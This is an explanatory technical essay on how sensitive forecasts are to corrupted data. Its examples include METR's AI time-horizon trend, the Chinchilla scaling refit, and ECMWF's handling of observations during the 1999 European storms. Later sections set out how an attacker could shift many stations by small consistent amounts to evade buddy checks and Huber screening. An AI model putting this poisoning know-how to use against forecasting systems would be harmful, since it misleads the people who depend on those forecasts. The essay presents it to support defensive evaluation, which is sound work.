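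| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the year-15 forecast | −0.36 | −0.18 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

If the value for year 10 is 10 megawatts too high, the forecast is 5.5 megawatts too high. The same error in year 0 makes the forecast 3.6 megawatts too low, because lifting the start of the line flattens it. An error in year 4 has no effect on this forecast.

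The test that needs the least computation is to change one value by various amounts, recompute the forecast each time and plot the forecast against the change. For the trend line, the plot is a straight line with slope wᵢ. For median regression it levels off, and for a neural forecaster it can have almost any shape. Testing ten error sizes at each position of a 512-value window takes 5,120 forecasts, which is practical for most models. But this test misses errors that do harm only in combination, and a neural network may respond differently in the next window.

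### Deleting one point

Another simple test is to delete a point, refit the model and see how far the forecast moves. The forecaster doesn't have to guess what a false value might look like. With least squares there isn't even a need to refit, because deleting point i changes the forecast by exactly

−wᵢeᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/Sxx

Here eᵢ is the residual, the recorded value minus the fitted one, and hᵢ is the point's leverage. In the example, leverage is 0.32 at both ends and 0.09 in the middle.

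Statistical software usually offers two standard versions of this test. *DFBETA* is the change in one coefficient, such as the slope, when a point is deleted. *Cook's distance* combines the changes in all the fitted values into one number:

Dᵢ = eᵢ²hᵢ / [p s² (1 − hᵢ)²]

where p is the number of coefficients (two for a straight line) and s² is the estimated variance of the errors. A common rule of thumb is to examine any point with a distance above 1. If the value for year 10 is 10 too high and the other ten points lie exactly on a line, its Cook's distance is 2.1, and deleting it corrects the forecast completely.

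Deletion measures how much a recorded value distorts the forecast now, which can be very different from how much it could distort the forecast if someone altered it. If the value for year 10 lies exactly on the line fitted to the other points, deleting it leaves the forecast unchanged. Its weight is still 0.55, so an attacker who alters it can move the forecast by 0.55 units for every unit of change.

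### How bad points hide each other

Single deletions can also fail when several values are wrong in the same direction. Suppose each bad value is 10 megawatts too high and all the others lie exactly on a line:

| Years with bad values | Forecast error | Error after the best single deletion | Highest Cook's distance of a bad point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.10 |
| 9 and 10 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 0.57 |
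| 8, 9 and 10 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 0.21 |

This is called *masking*. The bad points pull the line towards themselves, so it stays close to them even after the forecaster deletes one. With three bad points, the highest Cook's distance in the series is 0.26, at year 0. That year's value is correct, so deleting it would make the forecast worse.

A sensor that drifts out of calibration produces a run of bad values at the end of the series, so it makes sense to delete the last two, three and four values together as well as one at a time. This takes a few seconds, but it won't find bad values scattered through the series.

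### Searching for the most influential set

The thorough approach is to try every set of points. With 11 points there are only 165 sets of three, but with 1,000 points there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager proposed a shortcut in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020). *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies it to genetics, describes the steps:

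1. Choose the change that matters, such as an effect switching from positive to negative.
2. Calculate each data point's influence on the result, using a linear approximation around the full dataset.
3. Rank the points by how far removing them would push the result towards that change.
4. Add up the influences from the top of the list until the total predicts the change.

The metric is the smallest share of the data whose removal would change a conclusion. In the Oregon Medicaid experiment, a large randomized trial of health insurance, Broderick and colleagues found that dropping less than 1% of the sample could reverse the sign and significance of some estimated effects. This can happen even when the data contain no gross errors, and a larger sample doesn't necessarily prevent it.

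In a constructed example, 10,000 values are drawn from a bell curve with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 1. Their mean is five standard errors above zero, which most researchers would consider overwhelming evidence of a positive effect. But the largest 2% of the values average about 2.5, so dropping them reduces the mean almost to zero. With a million values, the mean would be 50 standard errors above zero, and dropping the largest 2% would still reduce it almost to zero. Standard errors measure how much a result would vary between random samples, so a small standard error doesn't rule out that the result depends on a small fraction of the data.

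The approximation in step 2 works best when the set is a small part of the data. On the trend line with three bad values, the ranking correctly picks years 8, 9 and 10, but the approximation predicts that removing them will lower the forecast by only 3.8 megawatts, and the true figure is 13.6. Each point's influence is calculated from a fit that still contains the other bad points, so masking affects this test too. Refitting once without the chosen points reveals the full effect. But if the approximation predicts that no small set can change the conclusion, nobody will think to refit, so trying every small set directly is safer for short series.

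### Worst-case changes and upper bounds

Tests that remove data don't cover a value that someone replaces with a worse one. For that, the forecaster sets a budget for the corruption and looks for the most harmful change within it. The weights give the answer directly for the trend line. If every value can be wrong by up to 1 megawatt, the worst case gives each error the same sign as its weight, and the forecast moves by

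Σ|wᵢ| = 31/11 ≈ 2.8

Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt would typically move the forecast by √(Σwᵢ²) megawatts, which is exactly 1 here. An attacker who can change one value by 1 megawatt can move the forecast by 0.55 megawatts, and one who can change two values by 1 megawatt each can move it by 1 megawatt.

With a neural network, the evaluator has to search for the worst change, for instance by projected gradient descent, and may not find it. To rule out a worse change than the one found, the evaluator needs to prove an upper bound on how far any change within the budget can move the forecast. The simplest method is to find the largest factor by which each layer can magnify a change and multiply these factors together.

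This bound is often too high to be useful. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 0.5, and the next multiplies the results by 0.5 and 4. The bound is 3 × 4 = 12, but the network as a whole multiplies its inputs by only 1.5 and 2. The true worst case lies between the damage found by the search and the bound, and for a large network that gap can be enormous. A bound also applies only to errors within its budget, so a guarantee for errors of up to 1 megawatt doesn't cover a misplaced decimal point that causes a larger error.

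### METR's time-horizon trend

Some of the most widely quoted forecasts about AI rest on trend lines with only slightly more points than the example. METR, a research non-profit, measures an AI model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a human if the model completes tasks of that length half of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) fitted a straight line to the logarithm of this horizon against release date for 12 leading models. The horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

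Kwa and colleagues also forecast when the horizon would reach one month of work (167 hours), applying 10,000 random perturbations for each of several sources of error, such as the choice of tasks and noise in the human times. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 would have moved the estimate to around 2027. The choice of data points could therefore shift the forecast by about the full width of the interval, although they had little confidence in the shorter trend because it was based on seven models.

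#### New tasks, old anchors

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The doubling times in days were:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The new tasks lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. The GPT-4 versions are near the start of the post-2023 trend line and the other two models are near its end, so these changes made the line steeper.

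The unchanged doubling time since 2019 is weaker evidence of a stable trend than it seems. METR didn't test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, the three earliest models, on the new tasks, so both fits use the same old values for them. These values have high leverage and help keep the fitted line from moving, so the unchanged doubling time doesn't show that new measurements of those models would have agreed with the old ones.

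#### The newest model

The other end of the line is harder to measure. In March 2026 METR (2026) published a study of how its modelling choices affect the results, with a focus on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 12 hours:

| Change to the data or analysis | Effect on the 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves for success against task length | Estimates vary by a factor of about 1.5 |
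| Success on every task shorter than 15 minutes | Falls to 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | Falls by roughly 25–40%, with great uncertainty |

The second row is strange because the model's results improve but its horizon gets shorter. The standard method fits an S-shaped curve that predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks. A few such failures make the curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing them makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon. Errors among the shortest tasks can therefore distort an estimate about the longest ones, just as data on small floods can distort an estimate of the 100-year flood.

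Opus 4.6 scored lower on private tasks almost entirely because it did very well on a handful of public ones. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. A small number of tasks also affected earlier models' scores. *How to game the METR plot*, an online essay, points out that an important range of task lengths contained just 14 tasks. A developer could try to raise a model's score by training it on similar tasks.

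A large error in the newest model's horizon has a smaller effect on the trend because the line is fitted to the logarithms of the horizons. A 40% reduction is 0.74 of a doubling. If the newest model were the last of 11 evenly spaced ones, a forecast five steps ahead would fall by 0.55 × 0.74 ≈ 0.4 of a doubling. With a doubling time of 131 days, this would delay the date when the trend reaches a given horizon near that point by about seven weeks.

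Errors shared by all the models affect the growth rate even less. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, correcting them lowers the line without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difference with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, horizons would reach one month 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving all the horizons would delay that by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

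*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, supports this. It accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't test one bias that might matter more. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times would be too short mainly for the hardest tasks, which would change the trend's slope.

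Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned another assumption, that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty could also flatten or steepen among tasks longer than any in the suite, and that no test on the existing tasks could detect this.

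By May 2026, the best models were close to the limit of what the task suite could measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The newest point on the trend line, which is one of the most influential, is therefore also one of the least certain.

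#### Deletion tests on other AI trends

*Think Fast* (2026) measures the horizons of models that answer without writing out their reasoning, and refits the trend without each model in turn. Removing GPT-3.5, one of the older models, lengthened the doubling time substantially. The researchers still call the trend robust to the removal of any model, because the wider error bars without GPT-3.5 include the original estimate. This standard is lenient, because removing an influential point usually widens the error bars and so makes them more likely to include the original estimate.

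*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, includes a test that is less vulnerable to masking because it drops the two newest models together. Dropping them changed the doubling time on the paper's main measure only from 2.7 to 3.0 months. However, the share of resampled datasets showing a break in the trend, after which progress speeds up, fell to 82%, compared with at least 91% in every other variation. The estimate of the recent growth rate is therefore more robust than the evidence that progress accelerated.

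### Refitting the Chinchilla scaling law

A *scaling law* predicts how a language model's error, or loss, falls as developers make the model larger and train it on more text. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models in 2022 and used the results to design a model called Chinchilla. One of their three methods fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

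where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. The other letters are constants to estimate.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 of the results from the positions and colours of points in a published chart. They then refitted the formula, leaving out five points with unusually high losses:

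| | Original fit | Refit without the five points | Refit with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 12,530 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.452 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 | 25.6 |

The five points are edge observations because those models had the fewest training tokens relative to their size. Including them makes B six times as large but barely changes the practical recommendation. The change in β offsets the change in B, so at 100 billion tokens, E + B/D^β is 2.01 without the five points and 2.02 with them. A sensitivity test should therefore measure changes in the forecast or decision that people will use, because an individual coefficient can change greatly with little effect on it.

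Bad data did not cause the much larger change, from 70 tokens per parameter to 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting errors instead of summing them, which made the values so small that their optimization software stopped too early. The published paper also rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The two other methods had already given a ratio of about 20, which DeepMind used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later perturbed the analysis in a range of other ways and also found the recommendation robust.

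The same mistake invalidated the original sensitivity test, in which Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data. The software stopped early on every resample, so the estimates hardly moved from their starting values, whatever the data. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how model size should grow with computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own 80% interval is about 50 times as wide and, for the largest training runs, allows anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

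### What to report

An evaluation should give readers enough information to judge whether a forecast is robust enough for their purpose. Four items cover most of this information, and the table shows them for the power company, assuming that yearly demand varies around the true line with a standard deviation of 3 megawatts, the forecast for year 15 is 106 megawatts, and the company will expand a substation if the forecast is above 100 megawatts.

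| Item | Trend-line example |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Typical error of 4.2 megawatts |
| Error by size and position of corruption | Per megawatt of error: 0.55 in year 10, 0.09 in year 5, −0.36 in year 0 |
| Number of points needed to reverse the decision | Three, if each can be wrong by up to 5 megawatts |
| What the attacker knows | Only the years and the fitting method |

Results should include each model's accuracy on clean data, because ratios such as the Relative Error Deviation can make a poor model look better than it is. If an attack raises one model's error from 1 to 3 and another's from 4 to 6, the second has the better ratio but the larger error both with and without the attack. Results should also show errors separately for each size and position of the corruption, because an average over the whole window would hide the difference between year 10 and year 4.

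The test should also count how many values an attacker must change to alter a decision. If an attacker lowers two values by 5 megawatts each, the forecast falls to 101 megawatts and the company still expands the substation. Lowering a third value brings the forecast to about 99, and the company no longer expands. How reassuring this is depends on where the data come from, because three independent meters are much harder to corrupt than three readings from one meter.

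The attacker's knowledge matters because the measured damage depends on how good the attack is. The worst case can be calculated exactly for the trend line, but an attack on a neural network gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Suppose a forecast gives equal weight to 128 inputs, and an evaluator tries 100 random combinations of upward and downward errors. The most damaging combination will typically do only about 22% of the damage of the true worst case, which pushes every input in the same direction.

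Evaluators can catch some weak attacks with simple checks. A larger budget shouldn't reduce the damage, and an attack with full access to the model shouldn't do less harm than a query-only one, as it did on TimeMoE. Adding search steps or random starting points shouldn't increase the damage much. If the system has a defence, evaluators should design the attack to get around it. They can also run the attack on a linear model first, where the worst case is known. If every value can change by 1 and the attack moves the trend-line forecast by much less than 2.8 megawatts, it needs fixing before anyone uses it to judge a neural network.

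## Screening out errors without discarding real extremes

A forecaster who knows which values would do the most damage if false still has to decide whether a particular surprising value is false. Rejecting any value too far from what the forecaster expected works well on ordinary days. During a record storm, however, the true readings are also far from what was expected, so this filter discards them when they matter most to the forecast. ECMWF, the European weather centre, changed its methods because it had this problem with real storms.

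### A strict filter meets a violent storm

Weather centres compare each observation with the background, their latest short forecast. The difference between them is the *departure*. As Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, explain, ECMWF used to run two checks on it. The first rejected an observation outright if

(observation − background)² > α²(σ_o² + σ_b²)

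where σ_o and σ_b are the typical errors of the observation and the background, and α was usually about 5. For automated pressure readings, both errors were around 0.5 hPa, which gives a combined error of 0.7 hPa. With a limit of six standard deviations, the check rejected surface pressures more than about 4 hPa from the background.

The second check, which ran during assimilation, assumed that an observation was either good, with normally distributed error, or a gross error, equally likely to take any value in a wide range. Suppose 1% of observations are gross errors, spread evenly within five standard deviations of the analysis. An observation then gets 98% of its normal weight at two standard deviations from the analysis, 81% at three, 12% at four and 0.1% at five. The weight falls this sharply because the check assumes that a gross error contains no information about the weather.

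On 27 December 1999, a storm later named Martin hit the French coast. At 18:00 UTC, one station reported a pressure of 963.5 hPa, the lowest reading at that hour. Neighbouring stations supported it, and meteorologists who analysed the data by hand found that all the French observations were correct. Yet ERA-Interim, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made years later with the old checks, rejected most of the pressure readings near the storm's centre and placed the storm too far east. At the station that reported 963.5 hPa, ERA-Interim had about 977 hPa (Holm, 2014, *Variational Quality Control*, a training lecture).

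That gap of 13.5 hPa is more than three times the rejection limit, so the check discarded the barometer readings even though the forecast was wrong. Those readings could have corrected the forecast. Without them, the error carried over into the next background.

### The Huber loss

The statistician Peter Huber proposed a compromise in 1964. If u is the departure in standard deviations, the *Huber loss* is

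ρ(u) = u² if |u| ≤ c, and 2c|u| − c² if |u| > c

The loss is the ordinary squared error up to the transition point c and grows linearly beyond it. An observation's influence on the analysis is proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 2u up to c and stays at 2c after that. A large departure u therefore gets c/|u| of the weight it would have in least squares. The method becomes least squares when c is very large and behaves like the median as c approaches zero.

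The table compares the pulls for c = 1, using the constructed example above for the old ECMWF method. Pulls are scaled so that an observation one standard deviation away has a pull of 1 under least squares.

| Departure (standard deviations) | Pull, least squares | Pull, old method | Pull, Huber loss | Huber weight relative to least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 | 50% |
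| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10% |

With least squares, one absurd reading can ruin the analysis. The old method ignores absurd readings, but it ignores true extremes as well. With the Huber loss, a single reading can do only limited harm, and several extreme readings that agree can still move the analysis together. (ECMWF calculates the weight as the ratio of the two losses rather than of their slopes, which gives 36% instead of 20% at five standard deviations. The pull is still limited, to less than 2c.)

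Tavolato and Isaksen chose the Huber loss after examining 18 months of departures from many kinds of instrument. The number of outliers kept falling roughly exponentially far from the centre, as the Huber loss implies. It would have levelled off if most outliers were gross errors unrelated to the weather. Tavolato and Isaksen suggest that automation has made such errors rare, since automated stations rarely swap digits or mix up east and west. When an automated station fails, all of its readings tend to be wrong, which makes it easy to find.

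Tavolato and Isaksen acknowledge that the departures aren't proof that the observation errors themselves follow this pattern, because every departure also contains error from the background forecast. But this ambiguity is a reason to keep outliers in the analysis, since some of them come from bad forecasts.

Tavolato and Isaksen (2010) report in *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* that ECMWF put the method into operation on 8 September 2009 and relaxed the first check from about 5 standard deviations to about 15. In a six-week trial on 5.4 million pressure readings from land stations, the share that the first check rejected fell from 0.58% to 0.19%, while the share that passed but got less than a quarter of the normal weight rose from 0.11% to 0.42%. Together, these two groups made up 0.69% of the readings before and 0.61% after. The new method therefore rejected or sharply reduced the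 weight of nearly as many readings as the old one, but it let most of them keep some influence.

### How much the storm forecasts improved

Tavolato and Isaksen reran the analysis of the 1999 storm with the Huber loss and the model version behind ERA-Interim. Every pressure reading that went through the new weighting kept a weight of at least 16%. The analysed storm centre moved west, in good agreement with the observations. By Holm's figures, its lowest pressure fell from 970 to 968 hPa, still 4.5 hPa above the lowest reading.

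The gain was also modest for Lothar, the storm that had struck one day earlier:

| Source | Lowest pressure, 26 December 1999 |
|---|---|
| ERA-Interim, old checks | 978.0 hPa |
| Huber loss, same resolution | 976.9 hPa |
| Huber loss, highest resolution tested | 974.3 hPa |
| Station reading | 962.4 hPa |

The new quality control reduced the 15.6 hPa gap by only 1.1 hPa. A finer grid reduced it by another 2.6 hPa, but most of the gap remained because the model couldn't represent such a small, intense storm. Better screening can keep a true extreme in the data, but the forecasting model must also be able to reproduce it.

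Over three months of ordinary weather in 2008, the new method slightly improved forecasts in the Northern Hemisphere and made no difference in the Southern. In one case in June 2008, the old checks had rejected balloon and aircraft readings high over North America, most of them only just outside the limits, and the five-day forecast for Europe then scored below zero on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the new method included those readings, the forecast improved drastically. Tavolato and Isaksen picked this case and the storms because they expected a large effect, so the three-month average is a better guide to the usual benefit.

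### Aircraft that reversed the sign

Some outliers are gross errors. From March to May 2007, Chinese aircraft reported temperatures above 0 °C with a minus sign, so 10 °C became −10 °C. For aircraft descending over the Northern Hemisphere, this gave the distribution of differences between reported and forecast temperatures an almost flat tail on the cold side. The old method assumed such tails for all instruments. Reports from mainly North American aircraft in the same months had no such tail.

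A temperature reported with its sign reversed is off by twice the true temperature in degrees Celsius. In the trial of the new method, the first check rejected low-level aircraft temperatures that differed from the background by more than about 6 °C under the old limits and about 24 °C under the new ones. If the background is right, the old check catches a reversed sign when the true temperature is above about 3 °C, and the new check only when it is above about 12 °C. A true 10 °C reported as −10 °C would therefore pass the new check. The Huber loss would limit the influence of each such error, but the errors are all in the same direction, so their effects would add up.

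The old method's assumption was correct for these aircraft, and its response was better. No fixed limit can suit both the aircraft and the French storm, because the size of a departure doesn't show whether the instrument or the forecast is wrong. Telling which is wrong requires other evidence, such as readings from nearby instruments or the instrument's own record.

### Comparing a reading with its neighbours

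A *buddy check* tests a suspicious reading against others nearby. Dee, Rukhovets and colleagues (2000), in *An adaptive buddy check for observational quality control*, developed a version at NASA that adjusts its tolerance to the weather:

1. Mark every observation more than two standard deviations from the background as suspect, without rejecting any.
2. Predict each suspect value from the nearby observations that aren't suspect.
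3. Clear the suspects that lie within a set tolerance of their predictions, normally three standard deviations.
4. Use the newly cleared observations as neighbours too, and repeat until no more suspects pass.

The adaptive part changes the tolerance in step 3. If the departures are independent of one another, it multiplies the tolerance by

a = √(average of u² over the neighbours that aren't suspect)

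where u is again the departure in standard deviations. On a calm day, the neighbours might typically be half a standard deviation from the background, which lowers the tolerance to 1.5. Near a storm they might be 1.5 standard deviations away, which raises it to 4.5. Suspect readings don't count towards a, so a wild value can't widen the tolerance for itself. The multiple Grubbs-Beck test in the US flood guidelines, Bulletin 17C, protects itself in a similar way.

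Dee and colleagues tested the check on the storm of 27 December 1999. With fixed tolerances, their system rejected the most important pressure readings and analysed a low of 978.8 hPa at 18:00 UTC, although the three lowest observations averaged 968.8 hPa. With adaptive tolerances, it accepted almost all the readings, and the analysed low deepened to 973.6 hPa. The result depended little on the threshold in step 1. Raising it from two to three standard deviations reduced the number of suspect observations at 18:00 from 186 to 111, but the final decision was the same for every observation.

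The adaptive check still rejected a ship's report of 879.8 hPa, which was clearly wrong and may have been 979.8 with one digit changed. But it also rejected a reading of 971.3 hPa from a station on the French coast that was probably right. The station reported 976.8 an hour later and 982.8 an hour after that, as expected from a storm moving quickly inland. The system treated all observations within six hours as simultaneous, so the station's later readings counted against the first one. Seven ship reports from that morning, probably accurate and among the first signs of the storm, were also rejected for similar reasons.

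The method also needs enough neighbouring stations. If only a few isolated stations observe an extreme event and all of them are suspect, the check rejects all their readings because there are no trusted ones to confirm them. The network over France in 1999 was dense, but over an ocean or a desert a true extreme may look exactly like an instrument fault.

### Neighbours that share a fault

Agreement between neighbours is good evidence only if they fail independently. Suppose each station has a 1% chance of being badly wrong. If the causes are unrelated, three stations are all wrong at once about one time in a million. If the same software processes all three readings and is faulty 1% of the time, they are all wrong one time in a hundred, and they still agree with one another. Data from the Chinese aircraft agreed in this way.

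Repeated readings from one instrument are an extreme case. While developing the Huber method, Tavolato and Isaksen found an Antarctic station whose hourly pressure reports were consistently about 18 hPa too low, probably because ECMWF's system had the wrong altitude for it. The following happened in their test:

- For the first week, the system rejected almost all of the reports, even with the relaxed limits.
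- The departure then shrank slightly, and a few reports got through. Each had a small weight, but together they pulled the analysis towards the false value.
- The next background started from that analysis and so lay closer to the false reports, which then gained more influence. After a few more 12-hour cycles, the background had moved by about 8 hPa.
- A separate program that corrects constant biases, but only up to 15 hPa, could now act on the station. It treated the remaining difference of 9 hPa as the whole bias, which left the analysis 9 hPa too low for the rest of the test.

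A simplified calculation shows why small weights weren't enough. If n reports all lie far from the background on the same side, and the system treats their errors as independent, the Huber loss moves the analysis by

n × c × σ_b²/σ_o

With both errors at 0.5 hPa and c = 1, one report moves the analysis by at most 0.5 hPa, however wrong it is, but twelve reports move it by 6 hPa. The formula gives the same result for twelve stations around a real storm as for one faulty barometer that reports twelve times, unless someone specifies which errors are related.

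Tavolato and Isaksen solved the problem by letting the bias correction handle differences of up to 25 hPa. The correction then removed 17 hPa from the station's reports, which made them usable. An earlier ECMWF system treated successive reports from a station as related, but ECMWF dropped this feature after introducing the bias correction in 2005.

### Blacklisting faulty stations

If an instrument is wrong for weeks, a forecaster can exclude it without judging each reading separately. ECMWF keeps a blocklist for this purpose, which has two parts according to its *IFS Documentation* (2026). One contains general rules, such as excluding a station that lies too far below the model's terrain. The other is a monthly list of stations whose recent reports have been too noisy or too biased compared with the background.

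Blacklisting works well alongside the Huber loss because it removes persistent faults, which would otherwise accumulate as they did in Antarctica, while the Huber loss limits the harm from occasional ones. When Tavolato and Isaksen removed the blacklisted stations from a set of pressure readings at tropical airports, the remaining departures fitted the Huber pattern well.

A blacklisted station isn't necessarily faulty. Many stations in Alpine valleys differ from the background by 5 to 10 standard deviations because the model's terrain is too smooth to include their valleys. Their readings may be accurate for the valley floor, but the model can't use them. A faulty station can also recover, and a list that nobody reviews would exclude it forever. *Automatic checking of observations at ECMWF* (Dahoui, Bormann and Isaksen, 2014) describes a program that looks for blacklisted stations whose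 data have improved.

The list is also slow to reflect new problems, because a sensor that fails or that someone tampers with today may have had an excellent record until then. ECMWF therefore runs automatic checks for sudden changes in the quality or supply of data, and staff decide what to do about the serious ones. They recorded more than 40 significant events in 2022, according to ECMWF's *How to monitor observations to ensure the best possible forecasts*. Dahoui explains in *Use of machine learning for the detection and classification of observation anomalies* that the automatic system detects problems well but is less reliable at judging how serious they are.

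### Current practice

ECMWF still uses the Huber loss for conventional observations, which include those from weather stations, ships, balloons and aircraft. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes the version that went into operation in May 2026. A reading from a land station gets one of three treatments, depending on its distance from the background in combined standard deviations:

| Distance from background | Treatment |
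|---|---|
| Less than 3 | Used, with no flag |
| 3 to 18 | Flagged but used, with a weight that depends on the later check |
| 18 or more | Rejected |

ECMWF now also repeats the first check as the analysis improves, so observations are no longer compared only with the original background. This should make the system more likely to keep a true extreme once other readings have moved the analysis towards it. By default, the system still treats the errors of different observations as unrelated.

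Satellite data have stricter checks. In 2014, Tavolato and Isaksen gave several reasons for not extending the Huber loss to them, including that cloud and rain contaminate some channels and create large groups of false outliers. *Atmospheric Data Quality Control and Its Impact on Data Assimilation* (Lorenc, 2009) describes the UK Met Office's operational system at the time, which calculated the probability that an observation was a gross error. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction has developed a method similar to ECMWF's, with smoother curves.

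Loose limits can make an analysis fail even when the observations are correct. *On the initialization of Tropical Cyclones* (Bonavita, Dahoui and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem with data from instruments that aircraft dropped into Hurricane Joaquin in 2015. Some of the measured winds differed from the background by more than 50 metres per second, partly because a small error in a hurricane's position causes a huge error in the wind at a given point. ECMWF finds the best analysis through a series of linear approximations, which work badly for such large corrections, and some of the analyses failed. Leaving out the winds prevented the failures but made the hurricane too weak. In July 2017, ECMWF introduced an adaptive check for these instruments.

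### Small errors that agree

All these checks detect readings that stand out, so they could catch the temperature jumps at the Paris airport but could not catch a large number of small changes that are consistent with one another. ECMWF doesn't flag a departure below three standard deviations, and the Huber loss gives full weight to any departure below c. The attack on GenCast needed far smaller changes, and a statistical test missed nearly all of them.

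An adaptive buddy check could even help such an attacker. Suppose the attacker controls most of the stations around a target and shifts each of them 1.8 standard deviations in the same direction. The threshold is two, so none becomes suspect. In the simplified formula, these shifts raise the tolerance for the target from 3 to 5.4 standard deviations and move its predicted value in the false direction. The target could then report a much larger error and still pass. This attack would require control of many stations, which is far harder than heating one thermometer, unless a single company or computer handles all their data.

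A patient attacker might need less of that control. At an isolated station, the attacker could let the background follow a false reading, as happened in Antarctica, then increase the error gradually so that no single departure looks large. One way to detect this is to run a second analysis without the station and check whether the two diverge. Tavolato and Isaksen discovered the Antarctic error only because they had a separate control analysis for comparison.

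## Training and aggregation methods that limit corruption

Some corrupted values will get past screening. Adversarial training and randomized smoothing are meant to make a model less sensitive to them. To limit the effect of poisoning, a forecaster can train several models on separate blocks of data and take the median of their forecasts. Smoothing and the median have mathematical guarantees, but both are narrower than they first appear.

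### Training on worst-case inputs

Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its error on the recorded inputs. *Adversarial training* adjusts it to reduce the error on the worst inputs that an attacker could produce within some budget. If x is an input window, y the true outcome, δ the attacker's change and θ the model's parameters, it looks for the θ that minimizes

average over examples of { largest loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all allowed δ }

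In practice, training alternates between two steps:

1. Search for the changes that increase the model's error the most, often by projected gradient descent.
2. Adjust the parameters to reduce the error on the changed inputs, with the true outcomes as targets.

The search has to start again after each adjustment, because the old changes may no longer be the worst ones. It can also miss the worst change, so the finished model is not guaranteed to be robust.

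#### The loss of clean accuracy

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, forecast the next day's average electricity load from the previous 168 hourly loads. Instead of searching for attacks to train on, they altered the training inputs with simple templates, such as doubling the last few hours. Doubling the last two hours raised the error on clean data from 7.6% to 9.8%, and doubling the last eight raised it to 20.7%. Protecting the latest values reduces accuracy on clean data because the forecast depends heavily on them. Attacks on recent loads also did much more damage than attacks on older ones.

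*Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (Xu and Teng, 2023) considers an attacker who blocks weather readings on their way to a power company, which then fills each gap with zero or the average. The forecasting network was small enough that Xu and Teng could calculate exactly which readings the attacker should block. Adversarial training generally reduced the attack's effect by more than half. Calculating the attacks took half an hour per pass through the data, or 1.7 minutes on many processors in parallel.

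Ilbert and Zhang (2023), in *Breaking Boundaries*, forecast phone calls at 100 base stations in Milan from the volumes 1, 2 and 24 hours earlier. (They call their attack poisoning, but it alters the inputs to a trained model.)

| Forecast | Error measure | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next day's average load | Average percentage error | 7.6% | 9.7% to 9.8% |
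| Hourly load from weather | Average percentage error | 6.07% | 6.88% to 6.95% |
| Phone calls in Milan | Mean squared error | 0.0173 | 0.0509 |

The loss in the last row is severe. The call volumes have a standard deviation of about 0.26 on the same scale, so always predicting the mean would give a squared error of about 0.07. The error with adversarial training is only a quarter lower. One likely reason is that Ilbert and Zhang trained this model entirely on altered inputs, whereas Xu and Teng also counted the error on clean ones.

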